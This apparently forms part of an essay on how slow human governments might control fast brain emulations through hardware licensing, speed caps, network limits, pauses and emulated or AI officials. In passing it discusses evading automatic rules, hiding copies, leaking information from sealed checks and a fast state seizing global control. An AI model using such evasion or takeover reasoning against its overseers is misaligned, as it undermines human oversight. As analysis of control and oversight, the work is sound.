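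Britain lost these colonies, but it had governed them across the same ocean for more than a century. A delay of weeks did not make government impossible, though it did limit what a government could demand. Four weeks before the fighting, the politician Edmund Burke, in his *Speech on Conciliation with America*, listed distance among six causes of the colonists' resistance. "Seas roll, and months pass, between the order and the execution," he told Parliament. He observed that the Ottoman sultan could not govern Egypt as he governed the provinces near his capital, and "governs with a loose rein, that he may govern at all". Burke wanted Parliament to make concessions, so he had a motive to stress the limits of force. But he could point to Massachusetts, which had managed for nearly a year without a governor or judges after Parliament abolished its old government.

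In practice, ruling loosely meant letting local governors decide. Sandberg argues that an empire can't hold a province that can raise an army before the capital's troops arrive, unless someone on the spot can respond sooner. Local agents sometimes used this freedom for their own purposes. Anderson's *Inadvertent Expansion* (2025) examines 251 cases since 1816 in which a great power took foreign territory by coercion. In 55 of them, or 22 per cent, people far from the capital planned and carried out the seizure without permission from its leaders. Anderson's analysis suggests that this was more likely where the capital had weak control over its agents. He counts only successful seizures, because failed ones often left little record, so the proportion among all attempts may differ. Fast messages did not guarantee obedience, since the unauthorised seizures include Japan's conquest of Manchuria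 in 1932, long after the invention of the telegraph.

The colonial comparison understates the problem for a slow government, because the ministers in London thought at the same speed as the colonists. Both sides had 74 days between the arrival of Gage's report in London and the King's proclamation. If a human cabinet took that long to respond to a revolt of kilo-ems, the rebels would have 203 subjective years. To match the British timetable, the cabinet would have to decide in an hour and three-quarters. It might have the advantage of being closer to the rebels, whose computers could be a short drive from the ministry rather than across an ocean.

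At a million times human speed, emulated minds would experience an hour's delay as 114 years. There is no historical precedent for governing with a delay that long.

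## Control through computers, electricity and networks

However fast emulations think, they run on computers that somebody has to house, power, cool and connect. This dependence is a human government's main advantage. The government can't outthink people who live through a year overnight, but it may be able to control the machines they need. It could license hardware, cap speeds, limit copies, restrict network links, pause emulations or cut off their electricity.

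### Licensing hardware

A licensing system would make anyone with enough computing power to run an emulation register their computers and admit inspectors. The government would have to know where the machines are, who controls them and what they are running. On present hardware, the machines would be easy to find, since a single emulation could draw as much power as more than 10,000 American homes. Licensing would become harder as hardware improved. Keith Henson imagined computers that draw only 20 kilowatts each, and an ordinary office building could hide several of those.

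Inspectors would also have to track rented computing time. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Shulman suggests that an emulation project could buy hardware in several countries, or secretly approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives who could lend it time on their server farms. A register of hardware owners would not reveal such a deal. Shulman thinks governments would be more likely to let private citizens own nuclear missiles than to leave emulation technology in private hands. Hanson replies that nuclear weapons are useful only for war, whereas firms and nations would adopt emulations because they are profitable. If he is right, strict licensing would be expensive because it would slow a very lucrative industry.

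Officials could run this system at human speed as long as data centres take months or years to build. They would struggle in the economy that Hanson forecasts, which doubles every few weeks. If the stock of hardware doubled every month, inspectors who checked every site in January would have seen less than 2 per cent of the hardware in place in July.

### Capping speed

A speed cap reduces s directly. Under the condition for control given earlier, a government that needs a day to notice, decide and act could stop a digital plot requiring six subjective months of thought if emulations ran no faster than about 180 times human speed. If the government needed a month, the cap would have to be about six times human speed.

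A speed cap need not reduce the amount of work done, because the machines that run one emulation at a thousand times human speed could instead run 100 emulations at ten times human speed. Owners would lose mainly on work that one mind has to do in sequence. Hanson lists "overly fast ems" among the likely market failures of an emulation economy. Status may be one reason. He expects faster emulations to rank higher, so each might pay for more speed to outrank the others, though they can't all succeed.

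To enforce a speed cap, officials would need to know how fast each emulation runs. Restricting the speed of chips wouldn't be enough, because an operator could speed up an emulation by adding processors. Inspectors would also have to check how many processors each emulation uses.

A speed cap also leaves the total amount of thinking unchanged. If 100 emulations at ten times human speed could share ten years of planning equally, they would finish in 3.7 days, the same time one kilo-em would take. Few plots could be divided so evenly, and 100 conspirators are more likely to be betrayed than one. Still, a speed cap would protect a government much better if the government could also limit the number of copies.

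### Limiting copies

Copying is difficult to police because it leaves the original untouched, and the copy may be on a machine that officials don't know about. During the 2008 debate, Hanson quoted his earlier argument about laws that would ban artificial workers, or allow only those created with enough wealth to live without working. Without "global and draconian enforcement", he wrote, the potential wealth would soon produce a "sprawling, unruly black market". He argued that modest enforcement would achieve only modest limits, and that huge numbers of cheap emulations would exist, legally or not.

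The more a legal limit on copying emulations raised their wages, the more a smuggler would gain by running an illegal copy. Without limits, Hanson expects competition to push almost all wages down to within about four times the cost of running an emulation. If a limit kept wages at 20 times that cost, anyone who ran an illegal copy could keep 19 of every 20 dollars it earned.

In 1994, Hanson advised politicians to tax copies rather than forbid them, and to give the proceeds to people who would otherwise lose out. The government would still have to find the copies to tax them, but evading a moderate tax is worth much less than evading a ban.

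Police could get help from legal emulations, which would have a reason to report illegal ones that undercut their wages. Hanson also expects mind theft to provoke great moral outrage. An illegal copy can't earn anything unless it runs on hardware, so if each one needed thousands of chips, inspectors who controlled the hardware could find most of the black market without watching everybody.

Saved states are much easier to hide than running copies. Hanson assumed in 1994 that a brain model would need 10¹⁵ bits of memory, or 125 terabytes, which would fit on a few current hard drives. His demand for strong surveillance therefore seems right for stored copies, and also for running copies once the hardware is cheap and small.

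### Restricting network links

The size of a mind gives a government some control over emigration. At Hanson's figure of 10¹⁵ bits, sending one emulation abroad would take the following time:

| Capacity of the line | Time to send one emulation |
|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 32 years |
| 1 gigabit per second | 11.6 days |
| 100 gigabits per second | 2.8 hours |

A state could therefore let its emulations talk to the world over a narrow line and still make it very hard for them to leave. Compression would shorten the time needed to send an emulation out, while a more detailed brain model would lengthen it. Limiting the line's capacity works however fast the emulations think, and nobody has to read their messages. Human censors could not keep up anyway, since a kilo-em can write a thousand days' worth of letters every day.

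Officials would have to know about every cable and radio link, and search travellers for storage devices. Even then, a narrow line could still carry bribes, orders and small programs. Restricting the territory to such a line would also reduce trade, because emulations that made films or games for foreign customers, as Shulman imagined, could hardly deliver them over a one-megabit line.

An official could cut the connection altogether in seconds. This would also disconnect any bodies or machines outside the territory that emulations inside it operate remotely. The government would need a separate line for monitoring, or it would be unable to monitor the territory when it was most worried about it.

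### Pausing and cutting the power

An operator can pause an emulation by stopping the computation and saving its state. When the operator restarts it, the emulation continues from the same moment and has felt no time pass. A pause therefore reverses the usual speed advantage, because ministers could debate for a week while the emulations planned nothing.

Officials must know which machines run a suspect to pause that person alone, but to pause everyone they need only operators who will obey and a complete list of machines. The machines would have to stop at almost the same time. If one site stopped a minute after the others, its residents would have about 17 subjective hours to react at a thousand times human speed, and nearly two years at a million times.

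Pausing a whole territory may be kinder than pausing one resident. If everyone stops together, families and workplaces resume as they were, and residents mainly lose business with the outside world. If the police pause a kilo-em suspect for a day, the suspect's spouse and colleagues live through 2.7 years in the meantime.

A government could also schedule pauses in advance. For example, it could let kilo-ems run for 14.4 minutes a day, or 1 per cent of the time. They would live through ten subjective days, and officials would then have more than 23 hours to review what had happened before the next run. The average speed would be only ten times human speed. This example is untested, and a plot that took less than ten subjective days could begin and end between two reviews. Owners would also want to use the idle hardware for other emulations, and somebody would have to review those too.

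Cutting the power is cruder. A circuit breaker works in a fraction of a second, but officials have to know about every battery and generator. Ten minutes of backup power would give emulations running a thousand times faster than humans a subjective week to respond, and would give those running a million times faster 19 years. Emulations with a recent saved state would lose only a few subjective minutes, but the cut would kill those without one. It would also stop any payment system or hospital service running in the same building.

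A government that deletes an emulation by mistake can't undo it, as it could with a pause. *Can software suffer?* (2014) reports on an article in which Sandberg asks when it would be right to "kill" or "revive" an emulation, and whether ending one copy matters if others are still running. Since nobody knows whether emulations would be conscious, Sandberg suggests assuming that they could have the same mental properties as the originals. On that assumption, pausing an emulation for a fixed time is like detaining it, while pausing it with no intention of restarting it is hard to distinguish from killing it.

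The philosopher Chomanski observes that the vulnerability of emulations has received less attention than other ethical problems they raise. That vulnerability is also a problem for government, because anything that lets a lawful authority stop or alter an emulation would let a thief or usurper do the same.

### If attackers can steal computing power

All these controls assume that a computer's owner decides what runs on it. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) ask whether emulation has predictable features that could make it catastrophically dangerous, and which policies could make it safer. Much of their answer depends on whether people can enforce property rights in CPU cycles, the individual steps in which a processor does its work. They think emulation would be comparatively safe if people can enforce these rights, but more likely to destabilise human geopolitics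 if cycles are easy to steal.

An emulation depends on computing power even more than a human depends on food and land. If owners can protect their computers, a group that wants more members has to buy or build hardware, which takes time and leaves records. If attackers can seize computers, the group can grow as fast as it breaks into them, and its new members can help it seize more. Attackers could also erase the emulations on a machine and use the undamaged machine themselves. Each state would then have a reason to strike before its rivals did. Its register of licensed hardware would also list computers that their owners no longer controlled.

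How much an attacker could gain by seizing chips depends on how much hardware each emulation needs. An attacker who seized 1 per cent of the AI chips forecast for the end of 2027 could run only about 50 emulations. If better software cut the hardware requirement a thousandfold, the same chips could run about 50,000.

One of the paper's scenarios is called "The Attacker Always Wins". A contributor to *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a discussion on the forum of the science-fiction project Orion's Arm, argues that matters might be even worse if capable AI came first, because it could probably hack or enslave emulations easily. That is plausible, but defenders would have AI too, and it is unclear which side would gain more.

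### Slow processors and early scans

Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its impact more gradual. They would limit emulations' speed without any enforcement, and a government could learn from a few emulations running at about human speed before it had to deal with millions running a thousand times faster. Hanson made a similar argument in 1994. He wrote that computers would keep improving while politicians held up emulation, so a delayed transition would be more sudden and would give the first few emulations a bigger advantage.

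This argument works only if computing power is the last required technology to be developed. According to Hanson, if computers come last, people see the transition coming and it is broad. If brain scanning comes last, people still see it coming, but it is narrow. If models of brain cells come last, it is narrow and unexpected.

In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) estimated when emulation might arrive by simulating many possible futures with different assumptions about computing, funding, scanning and neuroscience. He found a significant chance that emulation, if feasible at all, would arrive before 2064. A less detailed brain model was more likely to be enough in the futures where emulation came early, while computing power was more likely to be an obstacle in those where it came late.

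Since then, computing has moved well ahead of brain science. By the estimates given earlier, the world's AI chips could run 5,000 emulations at the end of 2027, if anyone knew how to make one. If that capacity doubled every two years, it would reach about five million by the end of 2047, close to Schons's optimistic date for the first human emulation. Eckersley and Sandberg may be right that it would be safer to start early, on slow computers, but the chance to do so is disappearing.

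Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. Many scans would then be ready when somebody learned how to run them, so the initial population of emulations would be larger. A larger population would presumably include people with different loyalties who could keep watch on one another, whereas copies of a few people might act as one faction. Eckersley and Sandberg are less confident in this prediction, which depends more on the scenario.

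Hanson's three cases suggest a problem with scanning many brains before emulation works. If scans accumulate while cell models lag behind, a single discovery could let a small group start running the scans as emulations with little warning. Hanson recommends speeding up work on cell models, which would make this less likely. The two proposals are compatible if scientists first learn how individual cells behave, then scan many brains, and only later work out how a whole brain thinks. The generic brain that Schons expects to come first would bring little of the benefit of scanning many brains, because the initial population would be copies of a single mind.

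### Open or secret research

Whether researchers should publish their methods also depends on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg think openness would make the technology safer if operators can secure the computers that run emulations, but may make it more dangerous if computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure.

If computers are secure, open methods and software would let many groups run emulations on their own machines, so no single project could easily gain the lead that Shulman feared. Outsiders could also inspect the software for faults. But anyone able to steal hardware could run the published software on it if computers are insecure. Eckersley and Sandberg point to some arguments that operators can keep these computers secure, and tentatively recommend open scientific methods and open-source software.

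However, openness would make licensing harder. A government can supervise the laboratories while only a few know how to make an emulation, but once the method is public, the government has to supervise all the hardware. Researchers also can't take back what they have published if computers turn out to be less secure than they hoped. This is a good reason to test the hardware's security before publishing the last pieces of the method.

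### How credible a shutdown would be

Even if a government can shut down every emulation, the emulations will take that threat seriously only if they believe the government would carry it out. That becomes less likely as the economy comes to depend on them. Suppose emulations produce 1 per cent of a country's output in January, their output doubles every month and everyone else's stays the same. By August, they would produce more than half of the total. A shutdown would have caused a minor loss in January but would be an economic disaster in August. If emulations also ran the power stations by then, humans would no longer be able to shut them down on their own.

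Copies abroad would survive a shutdown, which weakens the threat further. Hanson also expects competition to favour emulations who care little about losing one copy. In his 1994 essay, he compares the loss to forgetting a party after drinking too much. Emulations who felt that way would have little fear of deletion as long as a recent saved state survived somewhere. Emulations without one would have much more to fear, and many of them might have done nothing wrong.

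A general shutdown would punish the innocent along with the guilty. Copies could insure one another against fines, as Hanson proposed, but no payment could make up for being deleted. Obeying the law would not protect anyone from a general shutdown, so law-abiding residents would have a reason to report plotters, but also to hide copies abroad.

A short pause aimed at particular machines is a more believable threat because the government would lose less by carrying it out. If officials paused one firm of kilo-ems for an hour, it would fall six weeks behind its competitors. The pause could last a few seconds for a minor offence or a day for a serious one, and officials could restart the firm if they had made a mistake.

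### Which controls work at human speed

Officials who think at human speed can manage restrictions that are already in place when a plot begins. These include hardware licences, limits on the number of processors per emulation, low-bandwidth network links and scheduled pauses. Officials can spend months designing these restrictions, which stay in force while the officials sleep. Inspectors can look for violations at their own pace as long as hidden hardware takes longer to build than to find. Officials working at human speed can limit the number of copies of emulations only to the extent that controlling the hardware limits it.

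Emergency pauses, severed links and power cuts take effect within seconds of an order, but the order may come too late. If an official needs ten minutes to read an alert and confirm a pause, digital plotters who need six subjective months to think would still be in their first week at a thousand times human speed. At a million times, they would finish before the official had read the alert. Only a preset rule or an equally fast official could trigger the pause in time. A pause is the best response to trigger this way because humans could review it afterwards and a false alarm would lose only some hours of work, while an automatic power cut might kill people.

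## Officials and rules that run as fast as the governed

A government could try to keep up with fast emulations by hiring more human inspectors, but it would soon run out of humans. Suppose one inspector can oversee 100 person-years of activity a year, or 100 people living at ordinary speed. The government then needs:

inspectors = residents × s ÷ 100

| Speed of a million residents | Subjective years they live per clock year | Human inspectors needed |
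|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 1 million | 10,000 |
| 1,000 times human speed | 1 billion | 10 million |
| 1,000,000 times human speed | 1 trillion | 10 billion |

Ten billion inspectors is more than the number of people alive. One inspector per 100 person-years is only an assumption, but a looser ratio doesn't solve the problem. If each inspector covered 10,000 person-years, a million kilo-ems would still need 100,000 inspectors, and a million residents at the higher speed would need 100 million.

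Inspectors could check a random sample instead, as tax authorities do. 10,000 inspectors would check one in every thousand person-years lived by a million kilo-ems. To deter an offence that inspectors catch one time in a thousand, the fine must exceed a thousand times the offender's gain. A government might collect $100,000 for a $100 fraud, but no fine would deter a group that expects to overthrow the government.

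The number of inspectors needed depends on how much thinking the residents do in total, and a speed cap alone doesn't reduce that total. Hiring more inspectors wouldn't shorten the delay in each inspection, because each inspector would still read at human speed.

The government would need a fast proxy, meaning a program, an emulation or an AI system that acts for it at a speed comparable to the residents'.

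### Circuit breakers and the flash crash

Stock and futures exchanges already use the simplest kind of fast proxy, the circuit breaker, a rule that automatically halts trading when prices move too far too quickly. One circuit breaker tripped during the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and then recovered the same afternoon.

Staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated together. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) summarised their report and said there was no single culprit. Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers. One firm then used a trading program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth more than $4 billion. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between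 markets, spread the disruption to other exchanges within minutes.

The contracts were E-Minis, which track the S&P 500 index of large American companies and trade on an exchange run by CME Group. A fall in their price could trigger stop-loss orders, standing instructions to sell if the price drops below a set level. Those sales could push the price down further and trigger more orders. The exchange had a rule to interrupt such cascades. According to the Institute for Financial Markets (2011), the exchange stopped trading in E-Minis under this rule at 2:45:28 p.m. for five seconds, just as they reached their lowest price of the day. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange completed no trades.

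CME Group (2010) credits the pause with bringing in buyers and starting the recovery. The company had an interest in praising its own rule, and we can't tell from a single crash what would have happened without the pause. But the regulators' advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. The committee added that five seconds might be too short after a major news event.

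A rule that froze transfers out of the territory for five seconds would give kilo-ems, which run at a thousand times human speed, 83 subjective minutes to object, look for errors or withdraw their requests. Emulations running at a million times human speed would have 58 subjective days, while a human official would still have only five seconds. A freeze on one activity therefore helps mainly those who think fast enough to use it, including any plotters. To give humans time to think, the rule would have to pause the emulations as well.

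### What a rule can miss

A circuit breaker works only for events that its designers foresaw. The E-Mini rule dealt with cascading orders in one market, but in May 2010 American exchanges had no uniform rule for pausing an individual share after a sharp fall. In June, regulators approved a rule that required all US exchanges to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10 per cent in the previous five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). CME Group also wanted to abolish "stub quotes", placeholder prices at which a valuable share could sell for a penny.

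The people writing these rules worked at human speed. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the preliminary findings to 12 days after the crash, the full findings to 147 days and the committee's recommendations to 288 days. In those periods, kilo-ems would have lived through 33, 403 and 789 years. Kilo-ems that found a gap in a rule could exploit it for generations before a human committee recommended a fix.

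The flash crash was also an accident, whereas emulations might evade a rule on purpose. Under the 10 per cent rule, a trader could push a price down by 9 per cent every five minutes without triggering a halt. Residents who knew a rule could spend subjective years testing plans against a copy of it. The government could keep some thresholds secret or change them at random, but each rule would still respond only to the things it was designed to measure.

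The best triggers for an automatic rule are physical quantities that are hard to disguise, such as the amount of data leaving a building, the number of processors assigned to one emulation, or the electricity a site draws. A rule could pause a group of machines if any of these rose suddenly. Writing a rule to detect blackmail, or a meeting called to plan a coup, would be much harder.

Automatic rules would also sometimes pause innocent people. If false alarms happened once per thousand subjective person-years, a million kilo-ems would set off a million a year, or about one every 32 seconds. If a human needed an hour to review each alarm and worked 2,000 hours a year, the government would need 500 reviewers, far fewer than ten million inspectors. If the ems ran at a million times human speed, it would need 500,000 reviewers, and each mistaken pause would separate a resident from friends and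 colleagues for far longer as they experience it.

### Emulated police, judges and ministers

Crimes that nobody can describe in advance require officials who can investigate and use judgement. When Shulman asked whether a state could regulate competition among emulations, he likewise noted that "enforcement might be difficult without emulation police officers".

An officer's advantage depends on speed relative to the residents:

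delay for residents = officer's own subjective time × (resident speed ÷ officer speed)

Unlike a human government's delay, this delay doesn't grow with s as long as the officials speed up too. The table uses the same illustrative decision times as before, with officials who think twice as fast as kilo-ems.

| Decision | Time the officials experience | Clock time | Time the residents experience |
|---|---|---|---|
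| Emergency decree | 6 hours | 11 seconds | 3 hours |
| Urgent court order | 2 days | 86 seconds | 1 day |
| Statute | 6 months | 2.2 hours | 3 months |

With human officials, the court order would have taken 5.5 subjective years and the statute would have taken 500. If residents ran a million times faster than humans and officials ran two million times faster, the clock times would shrink a thousandfold but the last column would stay the same. For residents, fast officials would restore government at a familiar pace, or a slightly quicker one.

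The cost could be modest. Since an emulation's hardware needs are roughly proportional to its speed, the government can estimate what its police would require:

police hardware ÷ resident hardware = officers per resident × (officer speed ÷ resident speed)

If there were one officer per 100 residents, running at twice the residents' speed, the officers would need 2 per cent as much hardware as the residents (0.01 × 2). A million kilo-ems would need 10,000 of these officers instead of ten million human inspectors. Each officer would have to cover 50 person-years of residents' activity per subjective year, half the load assumed for the human inspectors.

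Shulman considers a much larger force, in which a government copies a trusted emulation's saved state billions of times to staff its army, bureaucracy and police, and replaces each copy after a short period of work. He suggests there might be one copy for each of the other residents. These officials would need as much hardware as everyone they governed if they ran at the residents' speed, and double that if they ran twice as fast. He points out that such a force could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or ban weapons of mass destruction, but could also create a permanent totalitarian state.

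The government would also have to keep faster hardware in reserve than the residents use. If residents already ran at the highest speed the technology allowed, officers could only match them. A speed cap that exempted the police would help by keeping residents below that limit.

Officers would also have to be close to the people they police. Kilo-ems who share a virtual room can be at most 15 kilometres apart. For an officer running at twice their speed, the limit is 7.5 kilometres, and for one running at two million times human speed, it is 7.5 metres. Such a police force could not work face to face with residents from a distant capital.

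### A state staffed by copies

In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Shulman described a scenario in which a leading nation develops emulation through a secret state project and scans only people with the right skills, high intelligence and proven loyalty. It then uses its server farms to run copies of them at various speeds. Many operate military robots and automated vehicles, and others monitor the human population. Some do research at a thousand or a million times human speed to make emulations more efficient. Within days, they begin building the infrastructure to extend their control to the rest of the planet.

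Shulman was describing fast officials who rule slow humans, but the same officials could police other emulations. His scenario shows why that would appeal to a government, which would need to find and train only a few good officers because it could copy them as often as the hardware allowed. A human police force that wanted 10,000 excellent detectives would have to recruit and train 10,000 people.

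Copying would also reproduce any mistake made in choosing whom to copy. If one detective had a blind spot about financial fraud, all 10,000 would share it, and a criminal who deceived one could try the same trick on the others. A government could reduce this risk by copying several different people. The officers might also not stay loyal. Hanson doubts that shared values would hold on such a scale. In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, he observes that species and organisations achieve much less loyalty in large groups than in small ones.

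Shulman also proposes using emulated officials to enforce treaties. Two states that distrust each other could form a joint inspection team from copies of each side's officials. The team would run inside an open-source program that protects it from tampering, and all its members would see the same information. Each member could independently alert the outside world to a violation. The two states would allow only short, public messages, to make it hard to send secrets in code. They would also regularly return the inspectors to earlier saved states, so that the inspectors could examine a military site without remembering its defences.

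Human inspectors can't forget what they have seen, which is one reason governments are reluctant to admit them. But the plan depends on both states trusting the program and the computers it runs on, because if one side could secretly alter the hardware, it could change what the inspectors saw.

### Faster leaders and sealed consultations

Officials in a fast society would have to manage one another as well as the public. Hanson expects managers to run faster than their subordinates so that each manager can coordinate more tasks. He thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible among emulations than among humans, partly because a leader could run faster than everyone else. A president running twice as fast as the cabinet would have two subjective hours to prepare for each hour the cabinet spends working.

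A leader could also fill sensitive posts with short-lived copies. Hanson uses "spur" to mean a copy that is created at the start of a working day and ended or retired when the day is over. Police spurs could examine private information and report only legal violations. Such an officer might read a suspect's entire correspondence, find an affair but no crime, and cease to exist without revealing the affair.

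Hanson goes further in *Bits Of Secrets*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, and describes a sealed consultation. Suppose the police suspect that a firm is holding a stolen copy of someone, and the firm says it can prove its innocence only by revealing trade secrets. An operator copies both the firm's owner and a police officer into an isolated computer. The owner's copy opens the files, and the officer's copy reads them and answers yes or no on whether the firm broke the law. The operator then releases only that answer and erases everything in the computer.

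Information could still leak through the length of the consultation, which the officer's copy could vary to send a message, or through the computer's requests for outside records. Hanson therefore recommends a standard duration, hidden access to a fixed set of sources and an answer of exactly one bit, a single yes or no. He also worries that the owner's copy might reveal that it had arranged to hurt the officer unless the answer was favourable, so an independent judge could join them with the power to void the result.

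Police could learn a lot from one-bit answers if they asked enough questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers can be enough to identify one resident out of a million. Courts would have to limit the number of consultations as well as the size of each answer.

The method also works poorly for human supervisors. A human minister can't enter the sealed computer. Hanson expects the first brain scans to destroy the brain, so a minister would have to die to send an emulation instead. The minister would have to trust the officer's answer without hearing any reasons. An auditor who later suspected a mistake couldn't check the evidence, because the operator would have erased it. The government could keep a locked record for a human court, but residents would then have to trust the government not to open it for other purposes.

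### AI systems as officials

A government might not need emulated officials if AI systems could do the same work. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that human-level AI will almost certainly arrive before emulation and be much cheaper. It estimates that the roughly 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, or perhaps about 200 copies if future models were much larger.

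By these figures, a government could assign one AI system to every emulation with hardware equal to 0.04 to 0.08 per cent of the residents' own, or 0.5 per cent with the larger models. Shulman's police force of one emulation per resident would need as much hardware as the residents. This comparison assumes that emulations and AI systems both run at about human speed. If the residents were kilo-ems, they and the AI systems watching them would each need about a thousand times as much hardware, so the percentages would stay about the same.

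AI would be especially useful for reading records. The 2026 post *Intelligence dissolves privacy* suggests that if language models can review phone records for a small fraction of what a detective costs, police might reasonably examine a hundred times as many. For a rough estimate, suppose each resident speaks and writes 10,000 words per subjective day, and an AI system can read a million words for a dollar. Reading everything would cost one cent per resident per subjective day, or about $3.65 billion a year for a million kilo-ems. A state whose residents do as much work as a billion people could afford that.

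Reading everything would leave residents almost no privacy and would still miss plans they kept in their heads. The post proposes "watchmen that watch the watchmen" to find and punish officials who abuse such a system. For a fast population, those watchmen would also have to be fast.

Being able to read files in bulk also doesn't guarantee quick decisions. A government can divide a million files among a million AI systems, but following a trail of evidence takes several steps that must be done in order. An AI system that needed ten minutes to investigate a suspicious payment could still stop most plots by ems running at a thousand times human speed. Against ems running at a million times human speed, it would be as late as a human official who took ten minutes. AI officials would then have to run on much faster hardware, just as emulated ones would.

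The case for AI officials rests on trust as well as price. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that engineers could build predictable behaviour into an AI system more easily than they could find it in a human mind, and that they can see more of what happens inside a language model than inside an emulation. It also expresses doubt that even a faithful emulation would remain trustworthy in such strange circumstances. Emulated officials do have an advantage in legitimacy, because people understand human motives from long experience and residents might more readily accept the verdict of a judge who was once human. The post gives this advantage little weight because biological humans could supervise with the help of AI. But that supervision would work only for decisions that can wait for a human, which rules out a trial that has to finish in an hour.

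The price estimates are for detailed emulations on present-day chips, and at those prices nobody could run a million kilo-ems. For such a territory to exist, emulations would have to become far cheaper, which might narrow the gap between them and AI. According to the post, AI should keep its lead because the brain did not evolve for efficient computing and much of its work is unrelated to abstract thought. AI seems likely to keep its lead in reading records and tracing payments. Its lead is less certain in judging whether a witness is lying or a threat is serious, although AI might well do that better too.

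### When a government needs fast proxies

A government could do without fast officials if it kept the population slow. If 100,000 human inspectors could each cover 100 person-years per calendar year, they could oversee a million emulations running at an average of ten times human speed. The government could enforce that average with speed caps or scheduled pauses, and it would also have to limit copying. The residents would do only a hundredth as much work as a million emulations running at a thousand times human speed, so the government would give up most of the economic benefit.

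If the government allows minds to run at a thousand times human speed, it still doesn't need a fast official for every task. Human inspectors can manage hardware licences and network limits, and preset rules can stop a sudden transfer of data. The government needs fast officials for harms that happen before humans can respond and that nobody could have described precisely enough in advance to write a rule.

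Many of the victims of such harms would be emulations. A human outside the territory might be fairly safe behind a narrow network link and an automatic pause, even if nobody investigated crimes inside. A resident whose copy somebody had stolen, or whose employer refused to pay wages, would need police and a court within days of subjective time, which for kilo-ems means minutes of clock time. A government that cared only about protecting humans could rely heavily on rules and physical barriers, but one that also wanted to give emulations ordinary legal protection would need fast police and judges.

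At a million times human speed, the government would need fast proxies for almost everything except the physical restrictions. It could pause the residents for every important decision, but if it paused them for a day for every second they ran, they would average less than 12 times human speed.

Lawmaking is harder to delegate. Fast legislators could pass a statute in 2.2 hours, but humans would no longer decide what the law should be. A human parliament could keep control of broad principles that can stay the same for centuries of subjective time, such as a ban on slavery. It would have to leave detailed and changing law to fast officials, or pause the residents while it debated.

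Humans would also struggle to supervise those officials. Ten thousand officers running at twice the speed of kilo-ems would together live through 20 million subjective years every calendar year. If a thousand human reviewers each checked 100 officer-years of work annually, they would cover 0.5 per cent of the total.

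## Whether slow humans can keep control of fast officials

Police officers who run at twice the speed of kilo-ems, or 2,000 times human speed, live through five and a half years during each day of a human minister's life. The minister hired them to keep up with the territory's residents, but the human government is too slow to keep up with the officers themselves.

Every government has a milder form of this problem. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, a research report on whether advanced AI could make institutions permanent, notes that people today can delegate tasks only to other people, whose goals often differ from their own. States respond with audits, inquiries and dismissals, all of which take time. Peter McCluskey, commenting on a blog post by the economist Bryan Caplan, considered a firm whose human owner checked on it once a day. Ordinary emulated workers would go three or four years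 of their own time between checks, about as long as sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries, and the top managers, who run faster, would go millennia. He expected a firm under close human control to be too static to compete with one that gave its managers more freedom.

Closer supervision would slow the officials down. In *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, Shulman (2012) notes that humans who check emulations' work for sabotage become a bottleneck, although he thinks a supervised research project could still go much faster than a human one. Police who waited for a human to approve each arrest would arrive years late in the emulations' time. So a human government would have to exercise most of its control before its officials started work, or through arrangements that run without its involvement.

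### Choosing and testing the original

A government can test a candidate for emulation far more thoroughly than any employer can test a human. Shulman suggests making copies of the candidate, putting them through psychological tests and staged situations, and observing their software directly to learn where their loyalties lie. If the government offers a convincing bribe to 10,000 copies and none of them takes it, a standard statistical rule implies that the true acceptance rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, about three of 10,000 officers later offered a similar bribe would accept it.

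That would be an excellent record for a police force, but it depends on the tests resembling the job. A copy that turns down a bribe in its first week may take one after 50 years among the people it polices. The government could run longer tests, since 20 subjective years take less than four days at 2,000 times human speed. But humans would have to judge the results and imagine in advance the temptations that a fast society might produce.

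Testing could continue after the officials start work. Hanson expects emulations to agree to enter occasional simulations that they can't distinguish from reality. An officer invited to join a coup would suspect a test and report it. This would deter disloyalty only while officers believed somebody loyal was still running the tests. If the conspirators had already captured the ministry and could prove it, the officer would have less reason to refuse.

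Caplan thinks it would be easy to make emulations obey. Slave owners used to send rebellious slaves to "breakers", who made them docile, and in a post at Econlib (2016) he calls emulation a faster way to get the same result. Humans would at first decide which brains to copy and the circumstances in which the copies woke up. In an earlier post, Caplan argues that an employer could run a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives, find out what they can do, and hold every other copy to that standard under threat of pain. He predicts that a large majority of emulations would be "effectively slaves with little human personality", and that their owners would have little reason to fear an organised rebellion. He considers this a great outcome for humans because he doesn't believe that emulations would be conscious.

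Hanson read the economic literature on slavery to look for support for this prediction, but reports in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* that he still couldn't find a rationale for it. One of Caplan's readers at Econlib objected from experience. He had employed a prisoner on work release who didn't dare disagree with him, since any complaint could have sent the man back to jail, and who worked better later as a free man. This is only one case, but the mechanism is plausible, and it would be worse in a police force, because an officer too frightened to contradict a superior won't report the superior's mistakes.

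In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson says that the docility of emulations doesn't matter much for most of his book, but it matters a great deal to a government that wants to employ them. Docile people obey whoever is giving the orders, and for most of an officer's subjective life that might be a forceful resident or another officer rather than a human minister. During the years between instructions, the officer would also need the judgement to apply the law to cases that no human had thought of. The best candidate would be stubborn about the law and hard to intimidate, but still accept correction from humans. Such people exist, but a test for docility would reject many of them.

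### Starting again from a saved state

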